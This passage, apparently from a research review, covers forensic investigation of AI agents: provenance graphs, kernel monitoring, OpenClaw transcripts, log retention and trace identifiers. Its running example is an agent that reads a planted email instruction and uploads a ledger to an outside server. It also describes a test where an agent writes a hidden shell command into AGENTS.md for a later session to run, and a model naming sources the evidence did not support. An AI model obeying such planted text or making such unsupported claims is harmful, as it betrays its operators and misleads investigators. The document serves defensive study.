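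Each of these steps depends on accurate timestamps. *Network Log Forensics* describes clock errors of 30 seconds in either direction as common on unmanaged devices, and errors of five minutes as possible. If the police server's clock is five minutes fast and the router reassigned port 61234 to another machine in that time, the translation entry that appears to match may identify the wrong machine. Time zones can cause much larger errors, so investigators convert all logs to a single time standard before comparing them.

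### Attacks relayed through other machines

An attacker can also use someone else's machine as a stepping stone, logging in to it and launching the attack from there, much as the worm spread through Sahib in the second Blaster experiment. The victim's logs may then be accurate but still lead investigators to the intermediate machine's innocent owner.

Haas and colleagues wrote a check for stepping stones that use SSH, a common program for remote logins. Zeek first looks for machines with simultaneous incoming and outgoing SSH connections. Because the two connections could be unrelated, it then queries osquery for all processes descended from the one handling the incoming connection. If the process with the outgoing connection is among them, someone logged in from outside and used that session to connect to another machine.

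This check requires osquery on the intermediate machine, which a victim can't install on a stranger's computer. Zhang and Paxson developed a method that uses only traffic, looking for connections whose packets have similar sizes and timing. King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, consider timing less robust than cause and effect, and note that following cause and effect also works for attacks with no interactive session, such as worms. But their method needs monitoring software on every machine in the chain, so it is mainly useful within one organisation.

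### Working backwards through processes and files

While the SSH check follows only the links from a process to its descendants, whole-system provenance follows many kinds of link. It records when a process starts another process or reads or writes a file, and arranges these events in a provenance graph, where an edge means that one process or file could have influenced another. King and Chen (2005) describe BackTracker, a system they first presented in 2003, which builds this kind of graph backwards from a sign of trouble, such as an altered file.

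BackTracker reads the event log backward, starting with the suspicious file and the earliest time the administrator knows it was wrong. Suppose file X has the wrong contents at time 10. BackTracker ignores the events at times 8 and 7 because they didn't affect X. At time 6, process C wrote to X, so BackTracker adds C to the graph with a time limit of 6, since nothing that reached C later could have affected that write. At time 5, C read file 1, so BackTracker adds file 1 with a limit of 5, and so on.

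Some events last for a period, such as two processes sharing memory. If an event from *P* to *O* lasts from time *x* to time *y*, and *O* has time limit *t*, BackTracker adds *P* only if *x* < *t*. It then gives *P* the limit min(*t*, *y*).

King and Chen tried this on a honeypot, a machine they had set up to attract attackers. In one case, the 24-hour log contained 155,344 objects (mostly processes and files) and about 1.2 million events. Working back from an altered login program, BackTracker cut this to 5,281 objects, still too many to inspect. King and Chen then filtered out files that nobody had changed, a few files that almost every session reads and writes, and small helper processes. This left 24 objects and 28 events.

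The remaining graph showed that the intruder had entered through the web server and downloaded a set of intrusion tools to disk. One of the researchers later noticed the strange file and ran it out of curiosity, which replaced the login program. An investigator who stopped at the logged-in user would have blamed the researcher, but the provenance graph led back to the intruder.

The method can also miss links between events. An intruder may steal a password, log out and use the password a week later. BackTracker can trace the damage to the second login but can't connect that login to the theft, because the link between them is in the intruder's memory. Filtering out files that usually add only clutter can also remove one that mattered. An intruder can also make innocent processes look like causes of whatever the intruder does next by reading files those processes have written.

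King and colleagues extended BackTracker to several machines by using addresses and the TCP sequence number, a counter that marks each packet's place in the stream of data, to match each packet's departure from one machine to its arrival at another. In a test with twelve machines, they broke into five, one after another, while simulated users generated over 2 GB of traffic. Following every packet would have produced an enormous graph, so the system followed only those that an intrusion detection system had flagged as suspicious. It worked back from an alert on the third machine to the public web server where the attack had begun, then forward to the other victims. It found all five and reduced 814,262 objects to 420, along with 19 packets. The backward search ended at the web server because the next machine was outside the network and had no monitoring software.

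### Long-running programs and false dependencies

King and colleagues ran into a different problem when they released an email virus on their test network. An email program may stay open all day and read many messages. BackTracker tracks the process as a whole, so it treats each message as a possible cause of everything the program does afterwards. The researchers had to modify the email program to report which message was open at each moment.

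The general name for this problem is dependence explosion. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu describe a user who keeps an email program and Firefox open for 29 minutes, receives 14 emails and visits 11 websites. One email links to a malicious page, from which Firefox downloads a Trojan. Tracing back from the Trojan leads to Firefox, which has 225 network connections in the graph, any of which could be the source. Tracing back from Firefox leads to the email program and all its messages.

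Timing alone doesn't show which connection the Trojan's file came from. The connection closest in time to the file's creation was to Google. Firefox queues file writes, and 21 harmless connections were active before this one was carried out.

Lee and colleagues' solution, BEEP, divides a process into smaller units. Long-running programs usually have a central loop that waits for an event, such as a click or an incoming message, handles it and waits again. All 94 programs the researchers examined had this structure. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit and also records when one unit leaves data in memory for another, as happens with Firefox's queue. In the Trojan example, this reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the right email and website. Across three case studies, the graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller, and the programs ran less than 1.4% slower. However,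 someone has to analyse and modify each program in advance.

Taint analysis is more precise because it follows individual pieces of data through a program's memory. But it makes programs run two to ten times slower, or worse, according to the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020). *HADES* (2024) divides activity more coarsely, by login session, which also limits false links between machines.

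The furniture maker's agent resembles the email program in this respect. Its runtime opened eleven emails and then uploaded a file. A graph with one node for the runtime would show all eleven emails as possible causes of the upload. BEEP's units might not separate them either, because the model's prompt carries text from one pass through the agent's loop to the next. This makes the passes truly connected, and BEEP would have to treat them that way.

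### How recent systems cope

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists dependence explosion as a recurring challenge. A small minority of processes and files cause the problem. *ProHunter* (2026) reports that over 99% of nodes in OpTC, a large data set of system activity, have fewer than ten edges. An agent runtime that stays open for days would probably be among the few nodes with ten or more.

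*SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose which edges to follow. Starting from an alert, the model fills in a prepared database query, reads details in the results such as command lines and web addresses, and picks at most three events to pursue. If a record is missing, it widens the query and may join two events with an edge marked "potential correlation". The researchers developed the system with the security team of a large internet company, where it has processed 53,849 alerts. Staff checked 980 of the investigations, and more than 96% had succeeded.

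Li and colleagues chose 125 cases with missing log records and 50 with complete logs for a controlled comparison. An investigation succeeded if it found how the attack had entered. The comparison included three academic systems (DepImpact, ATLAS and OCR-APT) and the company's previous tool, which used a language model with less guidance. The ranges cover three runs.

| System | Solved with complete logs (of 50) | Solved with missing records (of 125) | Overall success |
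|---|---|---|---|
| DepImpact | 50 | 0 | 28.5% |
| ATLAS | 22 | 9 | 17.7% |
| OCR-APT | 13 | 26 | 22.3% |
| Company's previous tool | 37–41 | 65–74 | 61.1% |
| SherAgent | 48–50 | 110–113 | 92.2% |

DepImpact would do better in daily use than its overall figures suggest, because missing records affect only 11.4% of the company's cases, compared with 71% of the test cases. With complete logs, it found the right entry point every time, though often alongside wrong ones, which the scoring allowed. SherAgent's advantage is with incomplete logs, where it has to infer some of the links. In 25 further cases that nobody could have solved from the logs, it still reported a solution two or three times, and its three runs agreed in 88.5% of cases. An investigator would therefore need to check any inferred link before relying on it as evidence.

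*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies kernel monitoring to AI agents. It intercepts the agent's exchanges with the model on the agent's own machine, where the text is not encrypted. It then links each of the model's replies to later system calls using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command appears in both. The monitoring increased running times by 2.9% on average. The first two clues fail if the agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later, after the agent has exited, because the system's scheduler starts the script and the time window has passed.

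*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with labels. When the agent sends a new, independent prompt to the model, the kernel gives the agent's process a numbered label, which passes to any process it starts and any file it writes. A program that later opens the file also gets the label. In a test with a scheduled script that connected to an attacker, the label linked the connection to the original request. Starting a new label with each independent prompt also keeps a long session from becoming a single node. The monitoring slowed the agent by at most 8%. However, Bao and colleagues tested only two attacks and have not measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones. In the invoice case, all eleven emails would probably fall under the label that began with the clerk's request, so the trace would tie the upload to the right task without identifying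 the email responsible.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also marks processes and files, with 0.2–3.5% overhead, but allows some false dependencies in exchange for fewer gaps. When a process started by the agent ends, Agent-Warden links the parent process to everything that had influenced the ended one, whether or not any data passed between the two processes. The graph therefore retains scripts that run for only a few milliseconds. Agent-Warden doesn't read prompts, and *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that low-level events alone can't distinguish a file deletion requested by the user from one induced by planted text.

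## What records does an AI agent leave behind?

Kernel monitoring can show that an agent's runtime opened a file or a connection, but it usually doesn't record the text that the agent read and wrote beforehand. Many agents save much of that text in ordinary files on the machine where they run. Gruber and Hilgert catalogued these files for OpenClaw in what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

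### How the OpenClaw study worked

The researchers read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They also installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and performed one action at a time, such as setting the agent up, sending it a text or voice message, adding a calendar event or having it start a subagent. After each action they saved an image of the whole disk. Software compared each image with the previous one and listed the files that the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. The researchers filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked their contents against what they had typed.

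This method ties each trace to the action that produced it. An investigator with a seized laptop usually has only one disk image, taken after the event, but can use the catalogue to find and interpret the same files. Gruber and Hilgert tested one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, left out main memory and network traffic, and didn't measure how long the traces survive. OpenClaw's code was changing quickly, so later versions may store the traces differently.

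### Transcripts and call numbers

Nearly all of OpenClaw's data is in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and the most useful files there are the session transcripts. Each transcript is a text file with one record per line. It starts with the session's identifier, start time and working directory, and records any switch to a different model during the session.

Each tool call produces two entries. The first has the tool's name, its arguments and a call number. The second repeats the call number and adds the output, a timestamp and an error flag. For a shell command, it may also include the exit code and running time. If the furniture maker's agent were OpenClaw, one entry would contain the request to upload the ledger and another would contain the outside server's reply. Both would have the same call number, so an investigator could match them without relying on timestamps.

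OpenClaw also writes runtime logs of the same events to a separate folder. Each user request starts a run with its own number, and the log entries for the start and end of each tool call contain both the run number and the call number. If a call is in the logs but missing from the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. The researchers released a program that automates this comparison. Deleting a session destroys very little, because OpenClaw removes it from an index and renames the transcript but leaves the contents on the disk.

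Transcripts can also help identify the person who made a request. Messages sent through Telegram, for example, include a header with the sender's name, username, account number and the time. The header identifies the account, but the investigator still has to show who was using it.

The transcript contains more than the user saw. With models such as Google's Gemini, OpenClaw shows the user only the final text, not the reasoning or tool calls. The clerk could have read a summary of the invoices while the firm's disk held a full record of the upload.

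### Scheduled tasks and subagents

OpenClaw keeps separate records of its scheduled tasks. One file defines each task, including its timing and instructions. Another lists each run and its outcome. A task can run inside the main session or in a session of its own, so an investigator who reads only the main transcript may miss it.

When the main agent delegates work, its transcript records the call that started the subagent, including the task and the new session's number. OpenClaw may later drop the subagent from its index, but the subagent's own transcript often remains on disk. An investigator can follow the session number from one transcript to the other to tell that a message labelled "user" came from the main agent.

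### What the agent knew and could do

OpenClaw's memory is mostly plain text. Besides the daily notes, it has a file of long-term memories, which OpenClaw adds to the prompt, and a profile of the user that grows as the agent learns about them. The disk holds only the current version of each file, but whenever the agent reads or rewrites one with its own tools, the transcript records the text involved, so an investigator can recover some earlier versions. The transcript doesn't record changes a person made in a text editor.

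The main configuration file specifies the model, the permissions and the messaging services through which people can reach the agent. OpenClaw keeps backups of older configurations with the date of the last change. An investigator can estimate which settings applied on a particular day from the most recent backup before that day, and can compare successive backups to see what changed. In the invoice case, this might show whether the firm restricted the agent's tools before or after the upload.

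### Five groups of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort these files into five groups, which they call planes and nickname after parts of a person. The table applies them to the invoice case.

| Group | Examples in OpenClaw | A question about the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition ("the Brain") | Reasoning text, changes of model | Did the agent mention the email's instruction before uploading? |
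| Identity and configuration ("the DNA") | Settings, personality files, credentials | Did the agent have permission to make web requests? |
| Knowledge and recall ("the Memory") | Daily notes, long-term memory, user profile | Had an earlier note mentioned the outside address? |
| Communication ("the Ears & Mouth") | Messages, attachments, settings for messaging services | What did the clerk ask for, and what did the clerk see? |
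| Actions and effects ("the Hands") | Tool calls and results, scheduled-task histories, subagent records | Which file did the agent send, and when? |

One transcript can supply evidence for several categories. The researchers checked the scheme against published lists of traces from two other AI systems, and every AI-specific trace fitted into a category. This was a fairly easy test because the categories are broad.

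The investigator collects this evidence before trying to explain an action. They then work backwards through the transcript to a user's message, a memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning, and place the action on the researchers' four-part scale. If the clerk had typed "upload the ledger to this address", the upload would be directly instructed. If the clerk had typed "send the supplier whatever they need" and the agent had chosen the ledger, the upload would be an interpretation of an ambiguous request. An upload that the agent began without any request would be autonomously initiated, and one that the investigator couldn't explain from the surviving records would be indeterminate.

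The boundaries are less clear in practice. Gruber and Hilgert treat the history of scheduled tasks as an indicator of autonomy because no user message comes just before a scheduled action. But a person may have asked for the schedule weeks earlier, in which case the agent was arguably following a direct instruction after a delay.

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence AI systems produce, also separates an agent's actions from their origin. It judges that existing forensic techniques are good enough to establish what an AI system did, but linking those actions to a user's input requires new techniques. Without that link, an investigator can't attribute a harmful action to a person.

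### What the files leave out

The most important omission is the full prompt. Before each query, OpenClaw assembles one from its standing instructions, memory files, tool descriptions and the conversation so far, but doesn't save it. The session index sometimes includes a report of which files went into the prompt and how many characters each contributed, though this may cover only the latest prompt. In long sessions, the transcript marks where a summary replaced older conversation. An investigator can therefore reconstruct much of the model's input, but can't be sure the reconstruction is complete.

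The runtime logs list the tools that were available to the model. These lists have no session number, so the investigator has to match them to a session by time. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. It does this at startup, so an investigator who restarts the agent to see how it behaves may destroy older logs that were still on the disk. Copying the disk before restarting the agent preserves those logs.

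OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning text the model vendor returns, so the amount in the transcript varies by vendor. Some models return their reasoning in full, but the vendors of Claude and Gemini return summaries, along with data that only the vendor can decrypt. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, though reasoning text may not be truthful.

A record can also contain a reference that nobody can look up. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in saved runs of agents doing simulated banking tasks. Before each tool call, the program asked the agent to list the inputs it was relying on, using short labels. In one run, the agent read a bill, paid the account number printed on it and gave "in-3" as its source. A separate table recorded that "in-3" meant the bill. Without that table, the log shows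 that the account number was in the bill, but not that the agent cited the bill.

The researchers gave logs from 64 such cases to two language models acting as investigators, with and without the table. In 28 cases, the models needed the table to identify the cited source and should have declined to answer without it. Anthropic's Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of the 28, and 22 of those answers were correct. A test that scored only correctness would have counted those 22 as successes, although the evidence didn't support them. Both models gave more properly supported answers when they had the table. OpenClaw's call numbers carry less risk of unsupported guesses because the transcript contains both entries that share a number.

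### The same request can leave different records

The Blaster researchers could search for port 135 because the worm used it every time, but an agent is less consistent. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file of things to check periodically. They fixed every condition they could control and still couldn't make the agent behave identically in repeated runs.

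The paper gives three reasons why an agent's records vary from one run to the next. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls. The prompt also varies, because memory files and other material change between runs. Finally, outside services may return different answers at different times. In the tests, the reasoning text, the choice of tools and the agent's own notes varied, but files that ordinary software writes by fixed rules, such as settings and credentials, stayed the same.

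An investigator who finds no scheduled task can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Similarly, if the investigator repeats the clerk's request on a copy of the system and the copy doesn't upload the ledger, the original agent may still have uploaded it in response to the same email.

### Other agents

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, left much less evidence in an earlier study, *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave it three tasks on a Windows virtual machine: writing a program to count prime numbers, writing a sales email for car insurance, and showing how C++ code can crash. Two agents worked on each task. One received the researchers' opening message and then replied to the other agent in place of the human user. After three messages, the researchers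 stopped the program and examined the disk, memory and captured network traffic.

The disk showed when someone had installed AutoGen, and the script stored there could reveal the first prompt. The traffic showed encrypted connections to OpenAI's servers. Parts of the model's responses appeared in memory, but what survived varied by task. AutoGen kept no log of the conversation, because its developers had withdrawn the logging function. Walker and colleagues could therefore establish that the machine had run AutoGen, but found it difficult to link a particular output to that machine. They couldn't determine whether a person or an agent had written a given prompt.

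Some of the difference from OpenClaw may come from what the researchers looked for. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the AutoGen researchers used the traditional categories of disk, memory and network evidence, and didn't look for reasoning text or structured records of actions.

Coding agents resemble OpenClaw more closely. According to Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03*, a short guide by a French incident-response team, Anthropic's Claude Code stores a brief history of the user's prompts and a much fuller file for each session, which shows the message each reply answered, the agent's working folder, the model and the tool calls. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 02* describes a similar arrangement in Codex, whose session files also count the tokens (the small units of text a model processes) used for reasoning. An investigator who opened only the prompt history in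 either program would find the clerk's request but no sign of the upload.

### The model vendor's records

The vendor may have the text that the agent's machine did not save. By default, OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface through which other programs query its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Because each prompt contains the earlier ones, a single log entry could hold the clerk's request, the planted email and the ledger's contents as the model received them.

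Sometimes the vendor has only usage and billing records. Staeves and colleagues note that these may be the only evidence when the investigator can't access the model. The records could show that the furniture maker's account was active that morning, but not why the agent sent the ledger. To find the right account, the investigator can look for credentials on the agent's machine. Codex and OpenClaw both store keys or tokens there, which connect the installation to an account with the vendor.

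A vendor that also runs the agent holds more of the records. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Claude Code on the web runs in virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and that its outgoing traffic passes through a proxy for audit logging. Anthropic therefore holds evidence that would otherwise be on the operator's machine and network. When Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, Anthropic's routine usage statistics contain no code or file paths. The tool for fetching web pages sends Anthropic the name of each site to check against a list of unsafe sites, but not the full address or the page's contents. By default, this check runs even if another company hosts the model.

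### The tool server's records

A tool server is the machine that carries out an agent's request to an outside service, such as the email system in the invoice case. It receives the call's arguments and a credential, but normally not the prompt that led to the call. The email service's log therefore couldn't show that one of the eleven messages changed what the agent did next. The attacker controlled the server that received the upload and is unlikely to share its logs.

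A tool server's log is valuable because the agent didn't write it. AgentDFIR, a small open-source tool for investigating agents, grades each action by the evidence for it. An action is "reported" if the only evidence is the model's statement that it took the action, "observed" if the transcript contains the tool call, and "corroborated" if independent evidence from the machine or network confirms it. If the independent evidence shows that the action didn't happen, the grade is "contradicted". AgentDFIR can also check a transcript against the log of a gateway, an intermediary that passes an agent's calls to tool servers.

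### How long the records last

The following table gives default periods, which users and operators can sometimes change.

| Record | Holder | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's list of subagent runs | Agent's machine | 60 minutes at most |
| OpenClaw's runtime logs | Agent's machine | 24 hours |
| Claude Code's transcripts | Agent's machine | 30 days |
| Claude Code data from business accounts | Anthropic | 30 days |
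| Claude Code data from consumer accounts | Anthropic | 30 days, or five years if the user lets Anthropic train on it |
| API abuse-monitoring logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, unless the law or another need requires longer |

Suppose a supplier discovers six weeks after the upload that a fraudster is using its bank details. If the firm's agent was Claude Code with the standard settings, the local transcript and Anthropic's copy have probably both been deleted. An OpenClaw transcript might still be on the disk, but without the runtime logs that could reveal tampering with it.

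An operator can prepare for this by keeping its own copies. Claude Code has a setting that extends the life of local transcripts, and OpenAI offers enterprise and education customers logs from their ChatGPT workspaces that they can feed into their own security systems. Operators can also reduce what survives. Some of Anthropic's enterprise customers can arrange for it to retain no Claude Code data on its servers at all. Others can choose how long it keeps their chats, with a minimum of 30 days, but Anthropic doesn't apply that choice to agents it runs in the cloud. Once the chosen period ends, it deletes the data permanently. Consumers can delete individual conversations, which then leave Anthropic's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

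### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets a longer minimum, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise.

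These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the logging duties.

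The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but the furniture maker's invoice-summarising agent probably would not. For most covered systems, Article 12 defines the events to record by purpose, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, and doesn't mention prompts or tool calls. A log could therefore meet the six-month minimum and show that an agent made a web request without preserving the email that prompted it.

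## Why do tool calls not line up with network events?

Keeping logs longer helps only if an investigator can match them to each other. This was fairly simple in the Blaster trace because each connection left a firewall record at both ends with the same addresses and ports. A tool call has no such fixed relation to network traffic. It may produce no flows or hundreds, and the flows may come from another machine or begin a day after the call.

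### Eight kinds of mismatch

Some tool calls send no packets. If the furniture maker keeps the ledger on the agent's own disk, the call that opens it appears in the transcript but not in any network log. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools and exchanging calls and results. An MCP server can run as a program on the same machine as the agent and exchange messages with the runtime through its standard input and output, without using the network.

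Other calls are in the log but never ran. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that inspects each tool call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In tests, the gateway blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. Its audit trail includes blocked calls, so an investigator who searched it for the outside address might find a record of an upload that never took place. When a call is held, the agent waits up to five minutes for the reviewer, so the flow may begin minutes after the model requested the call. A call can also fail after it reaches the server, for instance because a password has expired, and then there is a flow but no upload.

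One call can also open hundreds of flows. If the agent opens a news page in a browser, the browser fetches images, scripts and advertisements from many servers, but the transcript has one line for all of this. Similarly, a shell command that installs a program may download dozens of packages that the program needs.

The reverse happens when many calls share one connection. Opening a new connection for every call is slow, so gateways keep connections open and reuse them. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration*, part of the documentation for its tool gateway ContextForge, reports that reuse improves response time by 10 to 20 times. The network log then shows one long flow that began with the first call. Later calls, possibly from other users' sessions, add bytes to that flow without starting new ones.

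A tool may also run on someone else's servers. If the model vendor runs a web-search tool in its own data centre, websites receive requests from the vendor's address. The furniture maker's network log shows only an exchange with the vendor, which looks much like any other model call.

Encryption hides the contents of a tool request. A flow record for the email service shows when the agent connected and how much data it sent, but searching the mailbox and deleting a message can look nearly the same.

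A tool call's effects can come later, in a different session. In one test of AgentLoupe, Bao and colleagues had an agent write an instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start. The instruction paired an ordinary query with a hidden shell command. A later, independent session read the file and ran the command when its user made an ordinary request. The second session's transcript would show the command, but the instruction's origin is in the first session. Subagents create a similar gap, because the main agent's transcript records the delegation while the subagent's process opens the network connection.

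Finally, several agents may share one credential. If the furniture maker gives all its agents the same key to the email service, the service's log lists the same account for every search, whichever agent made it.

### The ledger upload in four logs

The table shows how the upload might appear in four logs if the agent made web requests from its own machine. The entries are invented.

| Record | Time | Entry |
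|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | 10:42:07 | Call 81: web request, upload ledger.xlsx to files.example.net |
| Process event | 10:42:08 | Agent runtime, process 4127, opened a socket from 10.0.0.15 port 51820 to 203.0.113.9 port 443 |
| Network flow | 10:42:08 | 10.0.0.15 port 51820 to 203.0.113.9 port 443, TCP, 4 MB sent |
| Remote server log | 10:42:09 | Received ledger.xlsx from 198.51.100.7 port 61234 |

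These four records form six pairs.

| Pair | Shared identifier? | Other evidence for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Process event and flow | Yes: both addresses, both ports and the protocol | Time |
| Flow and remote server log | Only with the router's translation log, which links port 51820 to port 61234 | Time and amount of data |
| Process event and remote server log | Only with the translation log | Time |
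| Transcript and process event | No | Time; a DNS record that links the site's name to its address |
| Transcript and flow | No | Time; the same DNS record; the size of the file |
| Transcript and remote server log | No | Time; the file's name |

The transcript is the only record that shows why the agent might have sent the file, and it shares no identifier with the other three. Call number 81 links the request to its result within the transcript, but the runtime doesn't send that number to the operating system or the remote server.

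The mismatch hardly matters on a quiet machine. If the agent made one web request and the machine sent one large file in the same minute, an investigator can reasonably match the two. The file's name would strengthen the match if the attacker's server log became available. Matching by time becomes unreliable when many sessions send similar requests at once.

### How many calls could explain one flow?

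As an illustration with invented figures, suppose 40 agent sessions share one gateway, and each calls the same service 6 times a minute. An investigator has one flow from the gateway to that service and a list of calls from the transcripts. Because the clocks may disagree slightly, the investigator accepts any call within two seconds before or after the flow.

Expected candidates = sessions × calls per second per session × length of the window

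= 40 × (6 ÷ 60) × (2 + 2) = 16

The investigator is left with about 16 calls that could explain the flow, so a guess without other evidence would be right about once in 16 tries. If the action took three calls to the service, there would be 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 possible combinations, unless another record showed that all three came from one session.

The result depends heavily on how closely the clocks agree. With a tolerance of a quarter of a second either side, the expected number of candidates falls to 2. With 30 seconds, a common clock error on unmanaged devices, it rises to 240. The calculation also assumes that the calls are spread evenly through the day and look alike. Office workers tend to send requests at the same times, which raises the number of candidates at busy hours. An unusual feature, such as a four-megabyte upload, may rule out nearly all of them.

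### Following a call with a trace identifier

A trace identifier avoids the need to guess. It is a number that the first program attaches to a request and that every later service copies into its own log and passes on. The usual format is W3C Trace Context, a web standard that puts the number in a field named "traceparent". IBM's documentation gives this example:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

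The first two digits are the version of the format, and the long number after them is the trace identifier. The next number identifies the sender's span, a record of a single operation with its start and end. The last two digits hold settings, such as whether the sender is recording the trace. When a service receives the field, it opens its own span, records the sender's span as the parent, and puts the new span's number in any request it sends on. An investigator can then rebuild the sequence of requests as a tree without comparing clocks.

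If the 40 sessions used trace identifiers, the runtime would record the trace and span numbers beside each call, and the service would record them beside each request. Searching for the numbers from one request would then return one call instead of 16.

The identifier still wouldn't be readable in the network flow, because the "traceparent" header is encrypted. An investigator can connect the flow to the call only if the gateway logs the identifier together with the connection's port. If several calls share the connection, the gateway's log will list several identifiers for one port. The investigator can then match each call to an entry in the service's log, but can't assign the whole flow to one call.

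The method works only where services pass on the trace identifier. ContextForge normally does, but IBM leaves the identifier out of reused connections because the gateway's MCP library fixes a connection's header fields when the connection opens. If the gateway included the first request's identifier, every later request on that connection would carry it too, and unrelated requests would appear to belong together. The gateway still records the identifier, but the tool server's log lacks it, so the investigator has to compare times again for that step. Operators can turn off connection reuse to get complete traces, but this makes calls slower.

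A missing identifier is less harmful than a wrong one. With 16 candidates, the investigator at least knows the match is uncertain, but an identifier left over from someone else's request would point to a single, incorrect session.

### Support in tool protocols

A finalised proposal from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reserves the name "traceparent" for a trace identifier within "_meta", a field for extra information in each message. Because the identifier is part of the message, two calls on the same connection can carry different identifiers. This also works with a local tool server, where there are no web headers. The proposal describes how to send the identifier but doesn't require anyone to do so.

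Both programs have to store the trace identifier under the same name. A parallel proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, warns that one program might write the identifier under "traceparent" while another looks for it under "otel.traceparent". The trace would then break between them even though both support tracing.

Software libraries differ in how much they do automatically. Version 2 of the "mcp" library passes the identifier on by itself, according to the documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the project's Ruby library delivers the identifier to the tool server unchanged but leaves developers to connect it to their logging system. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, notes that the agent and the tool server produce separate traces by default. An operator who has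 installed tracing may therefore have a complete record of the agent's calls that doesn't include the tool server's work.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Programs also need common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for this, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. It defines spans for creating an agent, invoking one and running a tool. The fields most useful to an investigator are these:

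| Field | Content | When programs should record it |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.agent.id | The agent's identifier | If applicable |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | The session's identifier | When available |
| gen_ai.response.id | The identifier of the model's reply | Recommended |
| gen_ai.input.messages | The messages sent to the model | Only if the operator chooses |
| gen_ai.tool.definitions | The tools available to the agent | Only if the operator chooses |

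The session identifier would let an investigator collect all the recorded steps from the clerk's request. The reply identifier could help match the furniture maker's trace to the model vendor's log, if the vendor stores the same number. Recording messages is optional because they often contain personal information. With the default settings, the trace might show that the agent searched the mailbox, opened the ledger and made a web request, but it wouldn't contain the planted line. The agent conventions have no field for the user or the operator, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

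OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI and MCP are still changing. Version 1.39 added fields for MCP, according to a release history by the database company Greptime (2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI and MCP conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Field names can change between versions. Version 1.37, for example, replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep using the older names by default, so one trace may contain two names for the same field.

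Someone also has to add the recording code to each agent framework. OpenTelemetry (2026) describes this work as finding places to attach the code, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result and maintaining it as the framework changes.

### When one task produces many traces

A trace identifier links a request to the requests it triggers, but one task can span more than one trace. An agent may start several searches in parallel, retry a failed call later or hand work to a subagent on another system, and each of these can begin a new trace.

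In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) use "delegation" to mean the authority a user gives an agent to carry out a task. Ordinary logs and traces contain events, their attributes (such as time, account and tool) and the links between them, but they don't record which events belong to which delegation.

In one example, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. All five events occur close together under one user's account, and each has its own trace identifier. An investigator would find one task by grouping the events by time, two by grouping them by tool, and five by grouping them by trace.

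The proof generalises this example. If two delegations produced a log with at least two events, the events could be divided between them in more than one way. The log would be identical for each division because none of its fields depends on the delegation, so no method of analysis can determine from the log alone which division is correct.

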